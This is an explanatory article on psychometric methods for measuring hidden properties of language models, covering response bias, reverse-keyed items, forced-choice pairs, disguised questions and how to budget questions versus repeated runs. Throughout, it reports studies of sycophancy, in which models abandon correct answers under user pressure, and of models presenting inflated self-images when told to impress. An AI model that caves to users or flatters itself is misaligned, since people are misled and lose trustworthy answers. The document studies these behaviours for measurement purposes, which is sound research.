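# Estimating hidden properties of language models from many noisy questions

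## What is measured, and why one answer is weak evidence

A language model is a program that continues the text it is given, often to answer a user's questions. Many of its properties cannot be determined from a single answer, such as whether it prefers one outcome to another, what it counts as "harm", and how readily it drops a correct answer when a user objects. These are called latent properties because nobody observes them directly, and researchers infer them from many answers. The methods come largely from psychology, which has used tests to estimate ability and personality for more than a century. Researchers write many prompts that each provide weak evidence about the property, score the answers, and combine the scores into one estimate with a margin of error.

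The unit of measurement is a question, which is one test prompt with a defined way of scoring the answer (psychologists call this an "item"). Models usually generate text with some randomness, so asking the same question twice can produce different answers. We call each sampled answer a run.

### Giving way to a mistaken user

One hidden property of a language model is sycophancy, the tendency to give way to a user's mistaken opinion. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) defines it as a tendency "to subordinate truth-tracking to user agreement under specifiable conditions". In a simple test, a user asks the model for the capital of Australia. The model answers Canberra, the user replies "I think it's Sydney", and the model either keeps its answer or changes it.

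That exchange gives a yes or a no, and the result depends on several things besides the tendency itself. The most obvious is sampling, because a model that yields in 60% of runs looks either wholly compliant or wholly firm in any single run.

Wording also matters a lot. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), a bare "Are you sure?" changed between 4% and 11% of initial answers, while an explicit false counter-claim changed between 15% and 34%. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) gave models probability problems followed by a wrong suggestion in one of three forms. The most damaging form cut the models' performance by 34% on average, relative to their normal score; the other two cut it by 11% and 7%.

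The particular scenario also matters. A model may be certain that Canberra is the capital of Australia but nearly undecided about the boiling point of some obscure compound. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found that a mildly worded opposing opinion had an effect about 40 percentage points larger on questions where the model was nearly undecided than on questions where it was certain. It also matters how hard the user's claim is to check. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) covers 17,276 conversations with eight models. All eight almost always kept to well-established facts, whatever the pressure, but on logic puzzles they adopted the user's wrong answer more often as the number of clues needed to refute it rose.

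The last factor is the judge, the person or model that rates an answer. Two careful readers can disagree about whether a reply such as "Fair point, Sydney is certainly the city most people think of first" counts as giving way. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* had two independent judges grade each reply, partly because a single judge's habits would have directly affected the result.

### Random error and shared error

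These disturbances do different things to an average. Write the score on question *i* as

score*ᵢ* = θ + b + e*ᵢ*

where θ is the quantity the researcher wants, here the model's true rate of giving way. The term e*ᵢ* is random error, which differs independently from one question or run to the next. The term b is shared error, which pushes many questions or judges the same way. Over a large number of questions the random errors cancel, because some are positive and others negative. The shared error has nothing to cancel against, so the average settles at θ + b, however many questions the researcher adds.

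A small calculation shows how much averaging can do. Suppose one model gives way in 60% of cases and another in 50%, and a researcher asks each of them 25 questions. The standard error of the difference, which is the typical distance between the observed difference and the true one that chance alone produces, is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 25 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 25) = 0.14

The true difference is 0.10, so chance is larger than the thing under study. In somewhat more than one attempt in four, a test of this size would fail to show the first model as the more compliant of the two. With 1,000 questions each, the standard error falls to about 0.022, and the difference is four and a half times as large as the noise. (This assumes 1,000 separate questions with independent errors; 40 runs of the same 25 questions would not do.)

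Now suppose that all 1,000 questions express the user's disagreement in the same phrase, which raises the first model's rate by ten points and does not affect the second model's. The researcher still finds 60% against 50%, with a standard error of 0.022, and confidently reports a difference between two models that would have equal rates under any other phrasing. Asking more questions with the same phrase reduces the standard error but does not remove the bias.

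Comparing two models on the same phrase removes the problem only if the phrase moves both by the same amount, and there is direct evidence that wordings do not. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) reports on five models that handle images as well as text. A flat assertion of the wrong answer produced the highest average rate of sycophantic answers, about 58%, against 45% for an appeal to authority and 40% for social pressure. The same order held on average for the models' written reasoning, but social pressure ranked above authority for two of the models. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* found that the ranking of models when the user states an opinion was almost unrelated to the ranking when the user disputes the model's answer.

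Whether an error is shared depends partly on how the researcher designs the test. An oddity in a phrase affects every answer if all the questions use that phrase, but it largely averages out if each question draws its phrase at random from fifty. Much of the skill in writing questions is turning shared errors into random ones in this way. This method cannot remove errors common to every question the researcher is able to write, or to every available judge.

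Some shared errors come from test settings that testers often don't think to vary. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) compares models under a tight limit on reply length with the same models writing full replies. After a challenge such as "Are you sure?", the share of wrong answers that the models corrected was 6 to 31 percentage points higher with full replies, while the share of right answers they abandoned changed far less. A test that capped every reply at a few words would therefore have made the models look worse at reconsidering than they are, and asking a thousand more questions under the same cap would not have removed the error.

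### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that would reappear if someone repeated the measurement with equivalent questions. Validity is the degree to which the score reflects the property it is named after. Random error lowers reliability. Error shared across questions lowers validity, but often doesn't change reliability or even raises it.

In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, Lin (2027) distinguishes three kinds of reliability. A test has internal consistency if different questions about one property agree with each other, test–retest reliability if it gives the same result on another occasion, and parallel-forms reliability if differently worded versions with the same meaning give the same result. Language models can have high test–retest reliability but low parallel-forms reliability. Lin cites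 a study by Oh and Demberg in which relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the moral preferences that earlier work had found in GPT models. More generally, trivial changes to a prompt's format, such as extra spaces or a new order of examples, have moved accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points.

A reliable score can also mislead. Lin notes that some models agree both that they are extroverts and that they are introverts. Such a model has a response bias, meaning it tends to choose one end of the scale whatever the question says. If all fifty statements in a test describe extroversion, the model will agree with nearly all of them every time it takes the test. Its score will be very repeatable, but it will reflect the model's tendency to agree rather than its extroversion.

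Measuring sycophancy involves a subtler version of the same problem. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that a model changes its answer only when the pull of the user's suggestion exceeds how firmly the model holds that answer. The rate of changed answers therefore depends on both quantities. After further training, a model may change its answers less often because it holds them more firmly, even though the user's opinion influences it as much as before. The rate can be used to estimate how often users will talk the model out of a correct answer, but not to determine whether training made the model less deferential. Asking more questions won't help, because the rate will still depend on both quantities.

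Lin takes a demanding account of validity from the psychologist Denny Borsboom and colleagues, which requires that the property exist in the system and that changes in the property cause changes in the score. The first condition is easy to forget with language models. Researchers who measure "anxiety" in people can rely on existing evidence for it, but those who measure it in a model also have to show that the model has anything that can properly be called anxiety.

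### When there is a correct answer, and when there is not

Ground truth is the correct answer or score that a researcher could use to check an answer or a judge. Its availability varies greatly from one property to another.

In the easiest case, the model's answer is itself the measurement. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) follows sycophancy through the stages of training. One of its three tests presents a user who has stated a subjective opinion and counts how often the model's answer matches it. Nobody has to know which opinion is right, and if the model picks between fixed options, a few lines of code can count the matches. Most studies of preference also measure the answer directly, for example by recording which of two outcomes a model chooses.

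In other cases a correct answer exists but takes a lot of work to find. Suppose a user disputes a model's reading of a forty-page contract and the model changes its answer. The model gave in to the user if its first reading was right, but corrected a mistake, as a user would want, if that reading was wrong. Finding out which happened would take a lawyer an afternoon.

Separating harmful changes of answer from helpful ones is worth the effort because it can reverse the conclusion about whether challenges hurt a model's accuracy. *Room to Reconsider* measures both the cave rate *k*, the share of correct answers that become wrong after a challenge, and the correction rate *c*, the share of wrong answers that become correct. If a model starts with accuracy *a*, its accuracy after the challenge is *a*(1 − *k*) + (1 − *a*)*c*, which is higher than *a* whenever *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*). For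 a model with a cave rate of 10% and a correction rate of 30%, this threshold is 75%. Challenges lower its accuracy from 90% to 84% on easier questions, but raise it from 50% to 60% on harder ones. Without the correct answers, a researcher would know only how often the model changed its answer, and could not say whether this was a fault.

Finally, some properties have no agreed true value, however much effort we put into finding one. Another test in *Don't Blame The Preferences* measures social sycophancy, which is excessive protection of the user's "face", or desired self-image, in replies about social and moral dilemmas. For example, a user describes a quarrel with a sister and asks who was in the wrong. The score is the share of replies judged sycophantic, but thoughtful people will disagree about how much tact is excessive. An expert can't settle this the way a lawyer might settle the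 meaning of the contract, because experts may disagree for good reasons. Agreement among judges therefore shows that they apply a similar standard, which may or may not be the right one.

### Where the idea of averaging comes from

Psychologists found that single observations are weak evidence long before anyone tested a language model. In 1929 Theodore Newcomb published a study of 51 boys in 21 situations at a summer camp. He kept daily records of behaviour, such as how much each boy talked at meals and how much time he spent playing alone. He expected the extroverted boys to be extroverted in every situation. But according to *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (Mischel, 2004), the average correlation between behaviour in one situation and behaviour in another was about 0.14. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the boys ranked in the same order in every situation, and 0 would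 mean that their order in one situation didn't help predict their order in another.)

Walter Mischel's 1968 book *Personality and Assessment* gathered four decades of similar findings. Single behaviours in different situations correlated at roughly 0.1 to 0.3, and many psychologists read the book as an attack on the idea of personality traits.

Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that the earlier studies had compared single acts, and that a single act is about as informative as a single item on an exam. According to Krahe's *Personality and Social Psychology*, Epstein treated each recorded act as one item of a "behaviour test", averaged each person's behaviour separately over odd-numbered and even-numbered days, and correlated the two averages. He claimed that the correlation rises with the number of days, and that a wide range of behaviour is stable when averaged over enough occasions. Rushton,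 Brainerd and Pressley extended the argument in 1983. They argued that many attempts to link attitudes or moral judgement with conduct had failed because the studies measured one or the other too few times, and they called the remedy the principle of aggregation.

Newcomb's own figure shows how strong the effect can be. If each of his 21 situations was an equally good sample of one underlying trait, an average correlation of 0.14 between single situations implies that the average over all 21 has a reliability of about 0.77. If he had watched the same boys in another 21 situations of the same kind, the two sets of averages would have had a correlation of about 0.77. Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency*, found the same contrast in daily life. Across 3,512 occasions sampled from 42 people, single responses were rarely consistent, but averages were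 highly stable.

Epstein distinguished four things to average over: people, situations, points in time, and methods of measurement. The last three carry over directly to language models, where situations correspond to different questions, points in time to repeated runs, and methods to different answer formats and judges. Averaging over one of these removes only the error that comes from it. A thousand runs of the Canberra question give a very precise estimate for that question, but they don't remove the error that comes from using only one question.

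Mischel accepted that averages are stable but objected that they discard information about the person. Two people may be equally aggressive on average, though one is aggressive towards people he has power over and the other towards people who have power over him. If each pattern recurs consistently, it is a fact about the person that averaging over situations erases. His later observations at another summer camp found that the type of situation mattered. A child's aggression when peers teased him only weakly predicted his aggression when an adult warned him.

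The objection applies with some force to language models. If a model adopts a user's error in 2% of cases about well-known facts and 50% of cases about hard-to-check puzzles, its average rate is about 12% on a test that is four-fifths facts and one-fifth puzzles, and about 40% when those proportions are reversed. Both averages are correct, but neither describes how the model behaves on either kind of question, and a reader who knows only the average cannot tell which mixture produced it.

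### Stating the target before measuring

An average therefore needs a description of what it averages over, and the researcher has to write it before seeing the results, because afterwards it is too easy to choose a population that suits the number. The description names the exact version of the model, since a later version may behave differently. It includes the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before the conversation, because an instruction to be agreeable can change the rate. It also says which situations the questions represent and what counts as a positive score. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin similarly propose that profiles of a model's tendencies carry a version number and apply only within a named domain.

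*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) states the population of questions that its sycophancy rate covers. It includes only questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic subjects, that the model answers correctly both before and after the options change places. This excludes lucky guesses that depended on position. The rate is the proportion of the remaining questions on which at least one stated wrong opinion changes the model's answer.

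Because that definition requires at least one wrong opinion to succeed, the rate grows with the number tried. If three opinions each had an independent 20% chance of success, the rate would be 49%. The definition's strict entry conditions can also leave few examples to average. One of the models, Gemma-2-9B-it, yielded only 12 usable examples in the condition where the user pushed back without naming an alternative. That was too few for the planned analysis of the model's internal workings, so the paper omits those results.

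In the running example, a complete definition of the quantity might be the share of cases in which the model's final answer is the wrong one that a user has stated as a personal opinion. The cases use the kind of factual questions students ask a tutor, limited to those the model answers correctly in both orders of the options. The wording of the user's opinion is drawn at random from a large set. The definition applies to this version of the model, with no system prompt and no limit on reply length.

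An estimate stated this exactly can be shown to be wrong. If another team writes new questions for the same population and finds a rate far outside the margin of error, the first set of questions shared some peculiarity. Another check is to replay the same conversations without the user's objection, a control that *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* looks for when it compares studies. If the model changes its answers just as often without the objection, the score reflects unsteady answers rather than the influence of the user's opinion.

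## Writing questions that carry information about the property

Once the target is defined, the researcher has to write questions whose answers depend on it. To measure the tendency to give way to a mistaken user, the researcher can ask the model to describe itself, for example by rating the statement "I change my answer when someone objects" from 1 to 5. The researcher can also describe a hypothetical user who insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia and ask the model how it would reply. A third option is to hold the conversation, object to the model's answer, and record what the model does.

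### Self-description, hypothetical choice and observed behaviour

Questions that ask a model to describe itself are the easiest to use. One short prompt yields a number, nobody has to grade the reply, and psychologists have published many tested statements. But models' self-descriptions often don't match their behavior. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) found this mismatch even with a questionnaire written for language models.

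Researchers who use self-description anyway can improve it by naming the exact behaviour. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared specific statements about a card game, such as "I intend to flip cards carefully", with broad ones, such as "I see myself as someone who is cautious". Only the specific statements predicted behaviour. But the question can also influence the behaviour it is meant to predict. Stated intentions about sycophancy correlated with sycophantic behaviour at 0.47 when both came from the same conversation and at −0.07 when they came from separate ones, so the self-description and the task belong in separate conversations.

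A hypothetical choice forces a trade-off that a rating lets the model avoid. A model can give both honesty and kindness the highest rating, but it has to choose between them in a scenario where an honest answer would hurt someone. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), values measured by questionnaire and by scenario choices correlated at only 0.3 in models and 0.4 in people, so the two formats are not interchangeable.

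Observed behaviour is closest to what most researchers want to know, but measuring it requires longer prompts and often a judge. Some behaviour is easy to observe in an assistant, such as giving advice, which it does routinely. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) measured impulsiveness with requests for advice. In one, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. The model replies in its own words, and a second model records which of two prepared actions the reply recommends.

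Questionnaire statements can become ambiguous when converted into such requests. For example, a statement about putting oneself in another's shoes is ambiguous when a user asks whether to help a friend study or to sleep before an exam, because the model could take the user's perspective or the friend's. Taubenfeld and colleagues therefore first rewrote the statements as advice, such as recommending that an upset person imagine the other's position. They dropped any that could not be expressed as advice, such as "I sweat when anxious".

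### Reverse-keyed questions

Most self-descriptions use a rating scale, which psychologists call a Likert scale. Ratings carry more information than yes-or-no answers, but they are prone to response bias, such as a tendency to agree with every statement. Averaging alone does not remove this bias.

Reverse-keyed questions can cancel a respondent's bias towards high numbers. For neuroticism, the tendency towards negative emotion, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. An anxious respondent agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, while a respondent who just favours high numbers agrees with both.

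Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, use this contrast to estimate the trait and the bias separately. Let θ be the respondent's level of the trait, *m* the midpoint of the scale, and b the response bias, which is how far the respondent shifts every answer towards the high end (a negative b is a shift towards the low end). Leaving random error aside, the mean answers to the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed questions are

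*F* = θ + b

*R* = (2*m* − θ) + b

The trait has opposite signs in the two lines, because a reverse-keyed question reflects it around the midpoint, but the bias has the same sign in both. Subtracting one line from the other removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

θ = *m* + (*F* − *R*)/2

b = (*F* + *R*)/2 − *m*

Suppose a model averages 4.0 on forward-keyed questions and 3.6 on reverse-keyed questions before reverse scoring, on a 5-point scale with midpoint 3. Half the difference between the means is 0.2, and adding this to the midpoint gives a trait estimate of 3.2. Half their sum is 3.8, which is 0.8 above the midpoint, so the bias is 0.8. The model is barely above neutral on the trait but has a strong bias towards agreement. A test with only forward-keyed questions would have given a trait estimate of 4.0.

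Adding a few reverse-keyed questions removes only part of the bias. Testers usually flip the reverse-keyed answers (on a 5-point scale, they subtract each from 6) and average them with the rest. If a share *p* of the questions is reverse-keyed, this average equals θ + (1 − 2*p*)b. With one reverse-keyed question in five, the model above would score 3.68. It would score 3.2 only if half the questions were reverse-keyed.

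The trait estimate should be reported with the bias estimate. A model that answers 5 to every question has *F* = *R* = 5, which gives a trait estimate of 3. Its answers contain no information about the trait, even though a 3 looks like a moderate personality.

The method also assumes that forward-keyed and reverse-keyed questions measure the same trait equally well. "I do not worry about things" partly tests whether the model handles the word "not", so it is safer to express the opposite of worrying without a negation, as in "I keep my cool".

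### The order and wording of options

The same problem arises when a model chooses between options. If the risky lottery is always labeled B, a model that picks it every time may prefer risk or may just prefer the letter B. Labeling the risky lottery A in half the problems distinguishes the two, because a model that prefers risk will then answer A in those problems instead of always answering B. A researcher can also ask each question twice, once with the options in each order, and average the results.

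The balance has to exist within the test. Meyer and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options on all questions at once, and the distortion remained. They suggest reversing the scale on half the questions, which would take much less work than writing statements with opposite content, but nobody has yet tested whether it works.

People tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, but models may not need correcting for this habit. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found no sign of it in five models that were asked questions about legal texts in several wordings. On the English questions, GPT-4o chose the second of two named options (such as "void" rather than "valid") 37% of the time. When the question became "Is this clause valid?", it gave the equivalent answer, "no", 63% of the time.

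Braun concludes that models lean towards the word "no" whatever it means, because "no" was also common in reply to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?". But his counts look more like a lean towards rejecting the statement. Answering "no" to that question means that the clause is valid. GPT-4o chose that option 63% of the time under neutral wording, but only 43% of the time under this wording, and all five models moved the same way. German and Polish showed no clear pattern, and Braun tried only one prompt for each wording. On either explanation, a correction borrowed from human surveys would have made the English results worse, so the bias has to be estimated for each model.

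### How much response bias distorts models' profiles

Meyer and colleagues tested 56 models, 46 of them open for anyone to download and 10 proprietary. They used 29 instruments, each a scale or task that measures a single trait. Five came from a 300-item inventory of the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The other 24 measured attitudes to risk, through questionnaires and tasks such as choosing between lotteries. Each model answered each question in a fresh conversation, with random sampling turned off. For comparison, the team used existing answers from 20,993 people for the personality inventory and 1,507 for the risk instruments.

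The main test correlates forward means with reverse means across respondents. If respondents differ mostly in the trait, those with high forward means have low reverse means, and the correlation ρ is negative. If they differ mostly in bias, both means rise together and ρ is positive. Under the equations above, bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the variation between respondents. For neuroticism, ρ was −0.82 in people and +0.68 in models, so the bias shares were 9% and 84%. Across all five traits, the share was 9–16% in people and 81–90% in models.

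Response bias also made bad tests look reliable. Among models, the average correlation between an instrument's questions fell almost linearly as the proportion of reverse-keyed questions rose (r = −0.95 across the 29 instruments, compared with −0.41 in people). On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed questions, Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of internal consistency, was between 0.85 and 0.96, which most psychologists would accept as good. On balanced instruments, the correlation between questions was close to zero. Tasks did no better than questionnaires, so replacing ratings with lotteries doesn't avoid the problem.

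A tester can therefore change a model's profile by choosing which questions to ask. The model in the worked example scores 4.0 on only the forward-keyed questions and 2.4 on only the reverse-keyed ones, after their answers are flipped. The gap between the two scores is always twice the bias. Meyer and colleagues drew both profiles for every model, using instruments with both kinds of question, and found larger gaps than in the average person, even for leading proprietary models.

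Among the open models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), larger ones had slightly less bias, but the correlation was not statistically significant for any of the five traits. Proprietary models had less bias than open ones, averaging 0.23 on the study's index compared with 0.48. The average person scored 0.09.

The study doesn't show that the 81–90% bias share holds among the most capable systems. Most of the models it tested were small and open, with a median size of about 7.5 billion parameters, and the ten proprietary models are too few for a separate estimate. Five models gave the same answer to every personality question, but the bias share stays above three-quarters for each trait without them. The study also covers only personality and risk, and only models without an assigned persona.

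The figure describes differences between models, not any single model. If training had made all 56 equally agreeable, bias would account for most of the variation in their scores even if each model's agreeableness were real. The result is strong evidence against ranking these models by their questionnaire scores, but weaker evidence that none of them has the trait.

### Forced choice between equally flattering answers

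Balanced keying does not remove every distortion. A model trained to be pleasant may agree that it is considerate and disagree that it is cold. Its answers then move in opposite directions on forward-keyed and reverse-keyed questions, just as they would if it had the trait, so the trait estimate includes this effect. Psychologists call this socially desirable responding.

A forced choice can reduce it. If a model has to choose whether "keeps things tidy" or "has a vivid imagination" describes it better, it can't select both. This works only if the two statements are about equally flattering, since otherwise the model can pick the more flattering one.

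Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tested the idea on nine models. Two of them, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, first rated how desirable each personality statement was, and the researchers used the ratings to arrange 60 statements into 30 closely matched pairs. Each of the nine models then played 50 invented characters with known Big Five profiles, rating the statements singly and also comparing them in pairs. The models did both tasks twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to make the best possible impression. Across the nine models and five traits, the instruction to impress produced a significant shift in all 45 comparisons with single ratings and in 4 of 45 with matched pairs.

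The pairs provide this protection, but their scores usually matched the characters' intended profiles less closely than scores from the ratings did. Part of this loss may come from having 30 answers instead of 60.

Pairs are also harder to score. Counting how often each trait wins gives every language model the same total across the five traits, so one model can't score higher than another on all five, even if it has more of each. A valid comparison requires a statistical model of the choices, of the kind described in a later section.

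The experiment shows that matched pairs limit distortion when a model is explicitly told to impress, but it doesn't measure how much models overstate their good qualities without that instruction. Ratings are still reasonable when there is little pressure to look good. Matched pairs suit audits of safety or values, where that pressure is strong.

### Questions with an obvious purpose

Forced choice limits what a model can do once it recognises what a question measures. Another approach is to make the question's purpose harder to recognise. The statement "I see myself as someone who has a forgiving nature" is easy to recognise as a measure of agreeableness. A request for advice about whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend may also measure agreeableness, but its wording doesn't make that obvious.

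*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of question in eight open models. The researchers gave the models four standard questionnaires on values and personality, showing the rating scale in both directions and averaging the results. To represent ordinary use, they took 104 real queries from chatbot logs and advice forums, each with five prepared replies. Earlier work had linked the replies to values and traits by asking 681 people how closely each reply matched their own thinking. The researchers then calculated the probability each model assigned to each reply, and scored each value or trait by the probability of the replies linked to it.

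The questionnaires and everyday queries produced considerably different profiles. Two questionnaires on the same traits or values ranked them similarly, with average correlations of 0.74 for values and 0.77 for personality. Correlations between questionnaires and everyday queries were much lower, at about 0.3 for values and 0.11 to 0.26 for personality. When the researchers asked models to play a demographic group, such as older people, questionnaire answers shifted in roughly the way that group's answers differ in surveys, but the probabilities of replies to everyday queries did not shift this way.

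Models could also identify what the questionnaires were measuring. When asked whether an item measured a given trait or value, they scored between 0.69 and 0.83 on average for the questionnaires, on an accuracy index from 0 to 1, compared with 0.09 for the everyday queries.

This comparison alone cannot show that obviousness is the cause, because the everyday queries also differ from questionnaires in format, subject and scoring. In a further experiment, the researchers rewrote 84 questionnaire items to hide their purpose but kept the format and scoring. For example, "Is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say".

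After rewriting, the trait an item measured explained less of the variation in answers to the personality questionnaire. Its share fell from 0.49 to 0.24, with a drop in all eight models. On the values questionnaire, the share fell from 0.53 to 0.43, with a drop in only five of the eight models, which could be chance. The rewritten items might be worse measures of their traits. But rewriting also brought the questionnaire profiles closer to those from everyday queries, which worse measures would be unlikely to do.

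Instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests, seems to strengthen the effect, at least for values. Song and colleagues compared four models before and after this stage. The share of variation explained by the target value rose from 0.42 to 0.61 on the original values items but stayed at about 0.45 on the rewritten ones. The personality questionnaire showed no such consistent pattern.

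The everyday measure also has limits, because it uses prepared replies rather than the model's own, and outsiders cannot apply it to models whose developers hide the probabilities. Still, these results support using questions that resemble ordinary use when the target is behaviour in ordinary use. Direct questions remain useful for finding out how a model presents itself.

### Easy tasks that still tempt the model

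A disguised question can also fail by testing ability instead of tendency. If a model adopts a user's wrong answer to a hard physics problem, it may be deferential or unable to see the mistake. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) therefore wrote tasks easy enough that ability should hardly matter.

In one example, a model has to pick the pot with more money, and the researcher wants to know whether it prefers red. The red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101. A model that can compare the two numbers and still picks red has given up a dollar for the colour. If the blue pot held $200, only a much stronger preference would lead to the same choice. Varying the amounts therefore lets the researcher roughly measure how strong the preference is, while keeping the arithmetic trivial.

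Their multiple-choice questions have three options. Two appeal to opposite tendencies, such as seeking and avoiding risk, and the third is irrelevant or plainly worse than both. A model with either tendency should never pick the third, so picking it often suggests that the model is guessing or misunderstands the question.

Useful questions are ones the model can answer easily, but where the user's opinion is about strong enough to change its answer. Nearly every model keeps answering "Canberra" under pressure, so a thousand questions about capital cities would give them all scores near zero. Psychologists call a question's ability to separate high scorers from low scorers its discrimination, and a later section explains how to estimate it from the answers.

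### Varied scenarios, written by models and then screened

Asking sixteen questions about impulsiveness, each with a different story, averages out the effects of both the phrasing and the details of any one story. Sixteen rewordings of the Iceland request would average out only the effect of phrasing, because they would all share details such as the price of holidays and the five-minute deadline. Taubenfeld and colleagues wrote sixteen scenarios for each questionnaire statement, although they did not compare them with rewordings. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) specifies ten contexts, such as financial advice and cybersecurity, for each of 28 tendencies.

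Few teams can write thousands of scenarios by hand, so most use a language model. The model may misrepresent the property or repeat one idea of it in every question, which adds an error shared across the questions that more questions won't remove. Screening is meant to catch these problems.

Taubenfeld and colleagues had three human annotators check that each of 2,480 scenarios was a real dilemma and that its two actions gave clear and opposite evidence about the statement. They kept the 2,262 scenarios that all three approved and dropped the rest, about one in eleven.

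Romero and colleagues used one model to write 8,376 multiple-choice questions and a second model to check them. The first model wrote each question to target a level of a tendency, on a scale from −3 to +3, and recorded the range of levels at which a respondent should choose the correct option. The second model estimated that range without seeing the record. Its estimate matched both ends of the range exactly for 30.5% of the questions and was within one level at both ends for 83.2%.

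The second figure is easy to reach. The recorded ranges were of only six kinds, in equal numbers. Three started at the bottom of the scale and three ended at the top. A checker that could tell only which group a question belonged to, and always gave the middle range of that group, would match 33% exactly and come within one level every time. The check therefore gives little evidence that the questions separate neighbouring levels, such as +1 from +2. The team also kept every question, so the check measures the set's quality but does not improve it. A researcher who uses the battery would do well to drop the questions on which writer and checker disagree, and to have people read a sample of the rest, because two models can make the same mistake.

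## How many questions to ask, and how often to repeat them

A researcher who can collect 2,000 answers could ask 2,000 different questions once each, or ask 200 questions ten times each. Asking different questions nearly always gives the more precise estimate, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) provides the statistics for calculating the gain in precision. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions, and the goal is to estimate the model's average score over that population. The estimate depends on chance both in which questions end up in the test and in which answers the model happens to give.

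### Variation between questions and between runs

Suppose a model gives way to a mistaken user in 5% of runs on the capital of Australia and in 80% of runs on the boiling point of an obscure compound. The between-question variance measures how widely these rates spread around their average. The within-question variance measures how much the answers to one question vary from run to run, averaged over all the questions. For *n* questions with *r* runs each,

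variance of the average = (between-question variance)/*n* + (within-question variance)/(*nr*)

and the standard error is the square root of this. Extra questions shrink both terms, but extra runs shrink only the second.

Suppose the between-question variance is 0.10 and the within-question variance is 0.15. (For a yes-or-no score with an average of 50%, the two always add up to 0.25.) The two ways of spending 2,000 answers then give these standard errors:

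200 questions, ten runs each: √(0.10/200 + 0.15/2,000) = 0.024

2,000 questions, one run each: √(0.10/2,000 + 0.15/2,000) = 0.011

Repeating the 200 questions forever would only bring the standard error down to √(0.10/200), or 0.022.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found the same thing with real answers to MMLU. Running each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of using the same budget on new questions first and then, once those ran out, on new wordings of the prompt.

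Repeating a question is worthwhile when a new question costs much more than another run. If writing and screening a question costs as much as *c* runs, the best number of runs per question is √(*c* × within-question variance / between-question variance). With the variances above and *c* = 6, the best number is three. The researcher also needs at least two runs on some questions to estimate the two variances separately.

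Recording the probabilities of a model's answers, instead of sampling them, can remove the within-question variance. If the model picks between fixed options and its developer reveals the probability of each, the researcher can read a 60% chance of giving way, for example, directly from a single run.

Turning off random sampling, so that the model always gives its most probable answer, removes the within-question variance without repeating questions, but it can add as much variance between questions. A model with a 60% chance of giving way on a question will then always give way, and one with a 40% chance never will. Miller works through a case where the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Turning off sampling triples the between-question variance, from 1/12 to 1/4, which leaves the total unchanged. It can also shift the average score, which rises from 2/3 to 3/4 if the probabilities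 are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1.

### Questions that share a scenario

The figure of 0.011 assumes 2,000 unrelated questions. Suppose instead that the researcher writes 100 scenarios and words each of them in 20 ways. If a model gives way in one wording of a scenario, it will probably give way in others, so each new wording adds less information than a new scenario would. Statisticians call such a group of related questions a cluster. For clusters of *m* questions whose scores have a correlation of ρ within the cluster, the variance of the average grows by a factor known as the design effect:

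design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

With 20 wordings and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 4.8. The standard error rises by a factor of √4.8, from 0.011 to about 0.024, which is no better than ten runs of 200 unrelated questions. The effective number of questions is 2,000 divided by 4.8, or about 417.

Clustering can reduce the effective number of questions even more in real tests. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Miller found that the standard error was 1.34 points after allowing for the shared passages, compared with 0.44 points when he treated every question as independent. The test is therefore about as precise as one with roughly 1,000 independent questions. His method needs no advance estimate of ρ. For every pair of questions in the same cluster, it multiplies the two scores' deviations from the overall average, and adds these products to the usual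 variance. If scores in a cluster tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

Clustering questions makes a score less precise, by an amount that depends on what the questions in a cluster share. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested a small mathematics model on GSM-Symbolic, which produces many variants of each school problem from a template. A score from 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. Variants of one template correlated at about 0.74, so the 100 problems from ten templates gave about as much precision as 13 independent ones. But on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects, the typical correlation within a project was only about 0.03,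 and 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much precision as 26 tasks drawn at random.

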